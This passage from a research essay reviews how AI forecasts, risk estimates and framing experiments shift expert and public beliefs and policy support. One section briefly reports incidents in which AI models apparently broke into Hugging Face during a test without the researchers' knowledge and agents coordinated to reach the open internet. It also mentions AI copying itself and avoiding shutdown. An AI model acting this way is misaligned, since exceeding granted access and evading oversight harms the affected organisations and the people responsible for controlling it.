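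This revision was smaller than some of the forecasters' other answers would suggest. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did, a 2.3-fold difference. The real result fell short of their expectations by about as much as 5% falls short of 25%, but they divided their estimate by only 1.5, which is about half as large a change in log-odds. The comparison is rough because the medians are rounded and a trial of 2025 models should be less informative about 2028 than a trial of 2026 models.

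The forecasters revised their views much more on whether novices could make a virus from start to finish than on the risk of an outbreak. That is sensible, since the trial measured something close to the former, and an outbreak also requires that someone release the virus or let it escape, and that it then spread. Measuring one step in a risk model will usually change beliefs about that step more than beliefs about the final harm.

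The debate of 2023 changed the two groups' median odds of catastrophe by factors of only 1.2 and 1.33, while the trial lowered the median forecaster's odds by a factor of 1.5 with far less effort. The trial may have moved people more than argument does, but the comparison is uncertain because the trial concerned a narrower risk, its forecasters were not recruited for their opposing views, and neither project had a control group. The trial's forecasters also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, so some of the fall, and some of the much closer agreement in the second round, may have come from following the group.

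The forecasters first answered 0.3%, after o3 had already passed the virology test. The earlier experts' conditional forecast implied a figure of about 1.5% at that point. The two surveys used different people and slightly different questions, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about o3. Still, the gap suggests that the news had less effect than the experts had predicted.

Measurements can also conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training performed at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks when helped by LLMs. An expert who believes that knowledge is the main obstacle to making a weapon will find this alarming, while one who thinks the obstacle is laboratory skill will give more weight to Active Site's trial. Both can cite data, so they would have to settle which obstacle matters more before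 either result could bring them to agree.

### Forecasts that proved wrong

The 2022 tournament allows a different test because some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how much the participants underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
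|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. Either way, the superforecasters had reason to expect faster progress than they had before.

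Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued existing trends. The formula did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Even so, its success is some evidence against rejecting a forecast merely because it extends a trend line, as some of the AI researchers in Field's experiment did.

The institute reports no new estimates of AI risk from the participants after these results came in. There is some reason to expect only small changes, since superforecasters had raised their median estimate of the probability of extinction only to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. A superforecaster could admit that she had been badly wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad and barely change her estimate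 of extinction risk without contradicting herself.

### Revised dates

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, and there were 339 of them at the start, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

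The question that the institute had asked before was about AI's impact, although the title suggests revised dates. Panellists used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale to estimate how important AI would be by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both the first and eighth rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed.

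Among the experts who answered twice, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The overall rise of 0.20 is the same as if a fifth of the experts had moved up one level and nobody else had moved. Because the institute compared the same people, changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the shift. But nine months of news could have caused it in many ways, and nobody can trace it to a particular measurement.

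The panel also gave dates for AGI, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute reports no earlier answers to this question, so these dates can't show whether forecasts changed. The superforecasters also expected that in 2028 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this in 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts. The people and questions were different, but the change is what one would expect if superforecasters had learned from their failed predictions.

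Dates do change in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, though each survey used a new sample. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the results of the latest survey of AI researchers, which took place in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as chatbots became widely known. But when the 2024 question was about when AI could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The different wording thus produced a gap of 56 years, about three times the total change since 2016.

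### Forecasters who name their evidence

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, explains its revisions in more detail. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

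Their main evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

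A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

If AI can now do one-hour tasks and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three-year tasks takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one-year tasks saves only six more months. The group's real forecasting model is more complicated and lets progress speed up over time, but in this simple version the measured trend accounts for about three quarters of the change. The lower requirement, which is based on one man's impression of a new AI model, accounts for the rest.

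By August the forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of forecasting, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second drew on surveys of Anthropic staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo suspected the staff were exaggerating and used a figure of 2 times.

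He became more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, since he chose the inputs for all three. The group admits its members may have been subconsciously biased toward values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. It also clarified that its dates now assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes the April and August forecasts harder to compare.

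Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals with several published forecasts. Everyone in it who changed a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier, whereas only one person did so in 2025. This shared movement could reflect the same evidence or forecasters' influence on one another. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a little weight to AI company researchers' predictions that automated research is coming soon.

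These revisions are much larger than any the debates produced, and they came from people who had already spent years on the question. METR's data bore directly on their crux, because their model used the time horizon as its main input. The same measurements would do little to change the mind of somebody who doubted that success on software tests leads to the automation of a whole profession.

### Revised probabilities of catastrophe

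Earlier dates do not necessarily mean higher estimates of risk. The AI Impacts survey is one of the few that repeated a question about catastrophe. Researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, their median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

The median can double after only a small shift in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% or 10%. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at leading AI companies were underrepresented. The survey also came before the virology test, the laboratory trial and nearly all the other measurements described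 above, so it can't show how they affected anyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent estimates from the institute's panel, collected from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. The experts are again saying how their estimates would change. The institute could check this in 2030, but there are no earlier answers to compare these with.

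Comparing different surveys can make it look as if experts revised their estimates when they did not. The same panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. A few weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that 272 researchers had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. For the second group, $100 billion in damage was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the higher figure does not mean that experts had become forty times more worried.

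### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers then reported similar incidents. OpenAI and METR later found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. These incidents come much closer than a benchmark score to the demonstrations that the sceptics had asked for in 2023. They do not fully match the sceptics' crux about METR, which required AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

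No published survey seems to have asked the same experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe both before and after these incidents. On 11 September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and the Bloomberg article still gave the panel's spring figures as the experts' view. The institute was launching a dashboard that tracks such risks almost in real time, but the dashboard's forecasts come from AI models. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in August, after OpenAI's disclosure, but it attributed the changes to AI's abilities and revenue.

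A few individuals have spoken publicly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had worked on preventing such outcomes for years, so his statement is not evidence about sceptics. People who had not changed their minds also had less reason to say so publicly.

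Some sceptics object to the estimates themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of a 2024 essay, argues that no validated method lies behind such probabilities and that current ones are no more rigorous than those of 2024. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face may not answer this objection, because it does not supply a validated method. But the essay's introduction calls for a broad AI safety movement, so someone can reject every p(doom) estimate and still want AI to be safer.

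The institute is well placed to fill the gap, because its round on catastrophe closed about a month before the break-in. It could ask the same panellists the same questions again, after having a randomly chosen half read METR's account of the incident. Many will already have read about it, which would shrink the difference between the halves, but their new answers could still be compared with those they gave in June.

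There is even less evidence on support for safety measures. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Most of these forecasting projects never recorded attitudes to a specific measure like this. Researchers would need answers to the same question from before the summer to show that the incidents or any risk estimate had produced the support Sandle reported.

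## The public and forecasts of automation

People outside AI research rarely see forecasts of when AI will match virologists, but they often see forecasts of how many jobs it will take. Researchers have tested how people respond to these job forecasts in several randomised experiments. Unlike most of the projects with experts, these experiments recorded support for policies as well as beliefs. Most of the policies, such as retraining workers or a universal basic income, are not safety measures in the narrow sense, because they would help people who lose their jobs without making AI less dangerous. Limits on automation come closer because they restrict the technology itself.

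### Near and distant dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested timeline forecasts in an experiment that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read about job losses from "transformative AI", which the text dated to 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group saw no date. The survey took place in March 2024, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from UC Merced, Menon's university. In the texts, experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

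Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no effect on policy preferences. The university's article differs slightly from this summary. It states at one point that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious, and it adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss.

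Each group had about 610 people. By the sample-size rule given earlier, the minimum detectable effect between two groups is 0.16 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points of support for a policy that half the public favours. When the three forecast groups are combined and compared with the control group, the minimum is 0.13 standard deviations, or 6.5 percentage points.

The null result rules out an effect above about 0.22 standard deviations, or 11 points of support, even if the estimate fell just short of significance. If the estimate was close to zero, the upper limit is 6 points. An increase of 3 or 4 points, which could decide a close vote, remains possible.

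The 2060 result is odd because anyone who was 31 or older in March 2024 will be at least 67 by the end of 2060, and so had little reason to fear for their own job even if they believed the forecast. According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Chance could also explain the result. With 610 people per group, a difference of 0.12 from the control group is statistically significant and a difference of 0.10 is not, so the 2026 and 2060 forecasts may have had almost the same effect.

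The dates do not seem to have changed beliefs much either. People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but the difference was not meaningful. If the average person shown 2026 had given a date three years earlier than the average person shown 2060, the learning weight would be 3 divided by the 34 years between the forecasts, or about 0.09. Most people apparently did not believe the forecast they read, so they had no reason to change their support for policies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which policies people would support if they came to expect mass automation within two years.

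### A number about one's own occupation

*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work in March and April 2022. Participants estimated their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%. Half the participants then saw a percentage for their own occupation next to their estimate.

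This percentage was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to the same question in May 2020, not the output of a risk model. Golin and Rauh told half of the people who saw it that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, where economists had analysed the survey. They told the other half that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference. A model's estimate would have looked much the same on the screen, so the experiment still shows something about how people respond to such figures.

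Some of the averages must have been very rough. At least one worker who had guessed 0% saw an average of about 100%. An occupation's average can be that high only if nearly everyone sampled in it answered close to 100%, which suggests a tiny sample. The experiment shows how workers respond to a surprising number, but they may have responded more strongly than such rough averages justified.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations of two indices. The redistribution index combines preferred taxes on income and robots with views on unemployment benefits, early retirement and a universal basic income. The other index covers government funding for adult training and for income support for the poor.

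| Number shown, compared with the worker's own guess | Redistribution | Training and income support |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 points lower | No clear effect | −0.25 |
| Less than 50 points lower | No clear effect | Close to zero |
| Less than 50 points higher | +0.12 | Close to zero |
| At least 50 points higher | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Workers who received the worst news wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. They also rated their chance of joining a union 9.3 percentage points higher, but they did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation.

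The worst news also appeared to more than double the basic income that workers wanted, but this figure is fragile. Golin and Rauh analysed the logarithm of the monthly amount plus one dollar, which gives great weight to changes from zero. If one worker in ten went from wanting nothing to wanting $3,200, about the control group's average, and nobody else changed their answer, the estimated effect would be roughly the same.

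Anchoring could explain part of the change in preferred taxes, which workers stated as percentages, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Workers also gave percentages when asked about retraining and changing occupation, and those answers did not rise. Support for training and income programmes did rise, even though workers expressed it by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

The average effect across all workers was small. About 55% of those who saw a number received bad news and nearly all the rest received good news, and the average gap was 2.4 percentage points. In the main results table, a gap of 100 points raised the redistribution index by 0.22 standard deviations (the text gives 0.34), so the average gap accounts for about 0.005 standard deviations. Seeing any number added another 0.06. An experiment that compared only group averages, with groups the size of Menon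 and Zhang's, probably would not have detected an effect this small.

Golin and Rauh also show why surveys without an experiment can exaggerate how much the fear of losing a job changes the tax rate workers want. In the control group, workers who saw no danger to their jobs wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their jobs wanted about a third, a difference of almost 20 points. In the experiment, seeing a forecast 100 points above their own guess raised workers' preferred rate by only 1.9 points.

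The two figures are not directly comparable, because workers probably moved their beliefs only part of the way toward the number. If their learning weight was 0.3 (an assumed figure), a 100-point increase in belief would raise the preferred tax rate by about 6 points, which is still a third of the difference in the survey. Most of the correlation probably comes from other differences between worried and unworried workers.

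### News that contradicts what people expect

The workers who reacted most had received a number far above their own guess. An experiment that used words instead of individual percentages also suggests that surprise matters. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany in February and March 2019, all of them working or looking for work.

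One randomly chosen group read that digital technologies can create jobs as well as destroy them, and that a study of several countries had found no net effect of robots on employment. Another group read that, according to the same study, robots had reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. The control group read neither message.

More than half of people expected digital technologies to increase unemployment. The reassuring message contradicted this belief and reduced concern about unemployment by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. The message about low-skilled workers had little effect, as Arntz and colleagues had predicted, because about 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally. Both messages came from the same study, so the source's reputation cannot explain why their effects differed. In a follow-up survey, the reassured participants had not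 returned to their earlier views.

However, surprise was not enough to change support for policies. People who were already pessimistic about technology accounted for most of the fall in concern about unemployment, yet their demand for government help did not change. After reading the reassuring message, optimists wanted less government help, while people with neutral views wanted somewhat more.

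The neutral group's response could be reasonable, since someone who learns that automation also creates jobs may see more point in paying for retraining. It could also be noise. If it is real, an average across everyone would hide two opposite changes in policy demand.

People who were not pessimists more often changed how much they worried about their own prospects and about inequality. The optimists' response may therefore mean that policy demand depends more on these worries than on beliefs about total unemployment. This would fit Golin and Rauh's experiment, in which the number was about the worker's own occupation.

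### Whether the threat has to be personal

Zhang ran three experiments on automation before her work with Menon. She found that raising awareness of workplace automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) and did not increase support for policies that would prepare workers for disruption. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs.

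Beliefs did change in these experiments. In a later version of their paper, Golin and Rauh (2023) note that Zhang's participants revised their views about automation. They call her results on public policy inconclusive, which is weaker than saying there was no effect. They also describe an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's estimates of automation risk in general, but not their estimates for their own occupations or their policy preferences.

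Together with the occupation-specific experiment, this suggests that people change their minds about policy only after they see the risk as their own. A worker can accept that AI will eliminate millions of jobs and still expect to keep hers. But the experiments also differed in their dates, wording and policies, so personal relevance may not fully explain the different results.

Information about people's own jobs does not always affect their politics. For *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022), researchers told Americans how exposed their jobs were to technology and asked them to choose between hypothetical candidates with different priorities. Learning about their exposure did not explain which priorities people favoured, but Republicans, and independents with low exposure, became slightly more supportive of Republican candidates. People choose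 candidates for many reasons besides jobs, so this information could easily change their support for a basic income without changing their vote.

Some newer experiments have given participants personalized information about AI specifically. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues. Workers watched videos of large language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

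This result is more relevant to safety measures than the others, although people may have wanted regulation only to protect their jobs. The videos also differ from a forecast, because a worker who watches an AI system do her main task does not have to trust a prediction about when such a system will exist. She may still doubt that it could do the rest of her job.

Researchers in China designed a trial that uses information more like a model output. They give people the share of China's workforce whose tasks large language models are likely to affect, with separate exposure rates for particular jobs. The outcomes include support for a universal basic income, social insurance and tax incentives for the AI industry. The trial was planned for December 2024 to February 2025. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

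### Words against numbers

Numbers can also have less effect than vague words. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested both with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Everyone read about a firm introducing a new computer-based technology. One group read a news article that mentioned only lost jobs and wages. Another read, without figures, that the technology would destroy some jobs, create others and possibly lower prices.

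The remaining group saw four tables with figures for the firm's prices and for the jobs and wages of its high-skilled and low-skilled workers. The researchers varied these figures at random to measure how much each one mattered. This format is quite close to a risk model's table, although the figures were invented and described one firm's decision rather than a danger to society.

People thought a firm's decision to automate was fairer when they learned about the benefits as well as the costs. A vague description without figures improved their opinion more than tables of figures did. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who saw no figures imagined larger net benefits than the tables showed. This result depends partly on the figures in the tables, since people judged automation much fairer when prices fell by 20% to 50% than when they did not change.

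Something similar could happen with AI risk. In the invented cybercrime example, AI raised annual losses from $40m to $96m. Someone who had read only that AI would "significantly" increase cybercrime might have imagined losses ten times as high. The table would then reduce her concern, even if she trusted it completely.

Adding benefits to an account of the costs, with or without figures, made no noticeable difference to policy preferences. All three groups liked retraining best and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least. The experiment had no group without information, so it cannot show whether all three descriptions changed preferences by the same amount.

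### General and specific policies

Battiston and colleagues found that words alone can change whether people want the government to act. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician's speech, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

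These statements contained more than predictions. The pessimistic one also promised policies to protect workers, so readers may have responded to the promise as well as to the warning. The statements' effects still help show what a smaller experiment might miss. If a forecast had as large an effect as the balanced statement, a comparison of two groups of 610 people would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

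All three statements slightly increased support for particular policies on redistribution, education and constraints on technology companies, even though the optimistic one had reduced the general demand for intervention. This may have happened simply because the statements made people think about AI. It may also be easier to persuade people that politicians should do something than that a particular policy is right. Results from a risk model that compares safeguards have to persuade people that a particular policy is right.

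The effect also varied by policy in the other experiments. Workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment wanted more redistribution after seeing that they had a high chance of losing their jobs, while workers who watched AI do their main task changed their views on regulation but not on redistribution. Perhaps people favour whichever policy seems to address the threat they have just seen, although no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of information. Support for retraining may also be hard to change because it is already so high.

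None of these experiments included questions about mandatory testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities or about licensing their developers. A worker who expects to lose her job has a direct interest in a basic income but less reason to care about a safety test, because an AI system could pass the test and still replace her.

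## The public and the probability of catastrophe

Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and few people have had to estimate the probability of one. Researchers have tried to change the public's views of this risk with arguments, a lecture, news headlines and emotional articles. When these included a probability, they also included something else that could have influenced people, such as a reason or the authority of experts.

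### Short arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. AI Impacts recruited Americans through the online platform Positly. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

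*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out ten of the texts, all of them arguments for worrying about AI. According to one, humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more capable AI would dominate humans. The eleventh text was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its actual claim was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

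In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 gave the same answer twice. If the changes had been random, a split this uneven would have occurred only about once in 80 polls. Many of the people who became less worried said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributes the drop to the counterarguments it printed under each argument. Under the one about dominance, for example, it pointed out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them. When it left the counterarguments out of two later polls, estimates rose overall.

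AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so another difference between the polls may have contributed to the lower estimates. It is still plausible that the counterarguments lowered them, and lowering an estimate after reading both sides can be reasonable if the case for worry is weaker than expected. A report on a risk model that lists the model's weaknesses could also lower the estimates of readers who began with high ones.

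In the largest poll, which presented no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This small rise is uncertain, because random changes would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

The most effective arguments concerned familiar human processes getting out of control. They were that people with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic, that AI would speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and that events would move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile agent came next. With only about 45 readers per text, much of this ranking could be due to chance. Two of the real arguments raised estimates less than the text about music did, and people rated that text the third most compelling of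 all eleven.

Participants' answers were also noisy. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut her estimate from 26% to 0%. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from a row of ranges gave much lower initial probabilities, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made low answers seem normal. The Forecasting Research Institute was also surprised to find that members of the public gave very different estimates depending on whether it asked for percentages or odds. Differences like these make a shift of 1.3 points hard to interpret.

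### An expert figure that lowered estimates

The least effective of the eleven texts was an appeal to expert opinion, although campaigners often use such appeals. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Commenters on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that many participants had already given a higher figure. The average first estimate in the poll was 24% and the median was 11%, so participants who trusted the experts would usually have had to lower theirs.

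Learning would produce this result without any backlash, even if people gave the 5% figure only a small weight. If everyone moved a tenth of the way to 5%, a person at 24% would fall to 22.1% and a person at 1% would rise to 1.4%. The average would fall by 1.9 points, more than the other arguments typically raised it.

A lower estimate does not necessarily mean less concern. Someone may type 24% without much thought, then learn that experts take extinction seriously and settle on a lower number that she now believes. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study that measured concern instead of probability. He gave each of 100 Americans, including 20 of his friends and relatives, one of four readings: a text on experts' views, an explanation of how AI could pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story in which humanity gradually loses control. Of the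 25 people who read about experts' views, 80% said they had become more concerned.

This figure is probably too high. Wilson asked people how the reading had changed their concern, and offered three answers for "more concerned" but only one for "less concerned". He had no control group, and friends and relatives who took the survey may have wanted to please him. The story about losing control had the largest average effect, followed by the expert text, but the differences among the four readings were not statistically significant. People also spent more than four minutes on the survey with the story and less than two on the one with the expert text, so length may have mattered as much as content.

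### A lecture at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event in March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

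Roughly 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. In each, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

The more people already knew about the subject, the less they tended to move:

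| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Ideal readers would show a pattern like this, since people who have read a great deal have already taken many of the arguments into account. The ML researchers in Field's experiment also changed their views little after reading short texts. But newcomers may be more likely to give the answer the speaker wants, or less able to think of counterarguments.

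Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between familiarity with the subject and people's estimates before the event. Afterwards, people who had known less about the subject tended to be more worried. There is reason to doubt that newcomers would stay as worried if they kept reading, because people in this audience who had studied the question much longer were no more worried than the newcomers had been when they arrived.

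The fall among experts is much weaker evidence than the rise among newcomers, because it comes from only two self-described experts. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that nobody in a group of ten did so. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have decided that they had known less than they thought.

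The study had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they were asked twice, or because they felt pressure to agree with the warnings they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Most had chosen to attend an event with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Soares, who gave the talk and co-authored the study, had a stake in the result. Forty people answered only the first survey, and people the talk didn't persuade may have been more likely to leave. If all 40 kept their original estimates, the share who raised their estimates falls from 33% to 22%, and the average rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4.

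The answers were also coarse, because participants chose from seven ranges. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range, so a rise from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points and a rise from 61% to 79% counts as no change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range.

The event also raised the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement started at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Agreement with this statement is closer to an attitude than a probability estimate is, but a person can call reducing the risk a priority without favouring licensing, a pause or any other particular safety measure.

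### Headlines

Most people will read about AI catastrophe in the news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. The control group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five headlines with opening text on one topic: existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

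The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by one point and nobody else moving. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they had run.

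These ratings are not probabilities, because the question combined whether AI could cause a catastrophe with whether it would. Someone may decide after reading the news that AI could kill everyone and still think it almost certainly won't. The researchers therefore split the question into separate ones in the later experiments.

The experiments did not consistently support critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. After reading about existential risk, people in the first experiment rated AI as more capable of causing present harms too. Those in the second rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction, but those in the third rated it 0.11 points higher. Whatever people had read, they thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

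Headlines therefore seem able to raise concern about catastrophe a little without reducing other concerns. But a headline combines a claim with a tone and often a well-known name, and it is unclear from the experiments which of these affected readers. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI, but their article focuses on whether concern about catastrophe distracts people from other concerns.

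### Fear, hope and regulation

There are ways to gain support for regulation other than raising people's estimate of a risk. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. Each article explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

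The frightening article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. Of the people who read the frightening article, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low".

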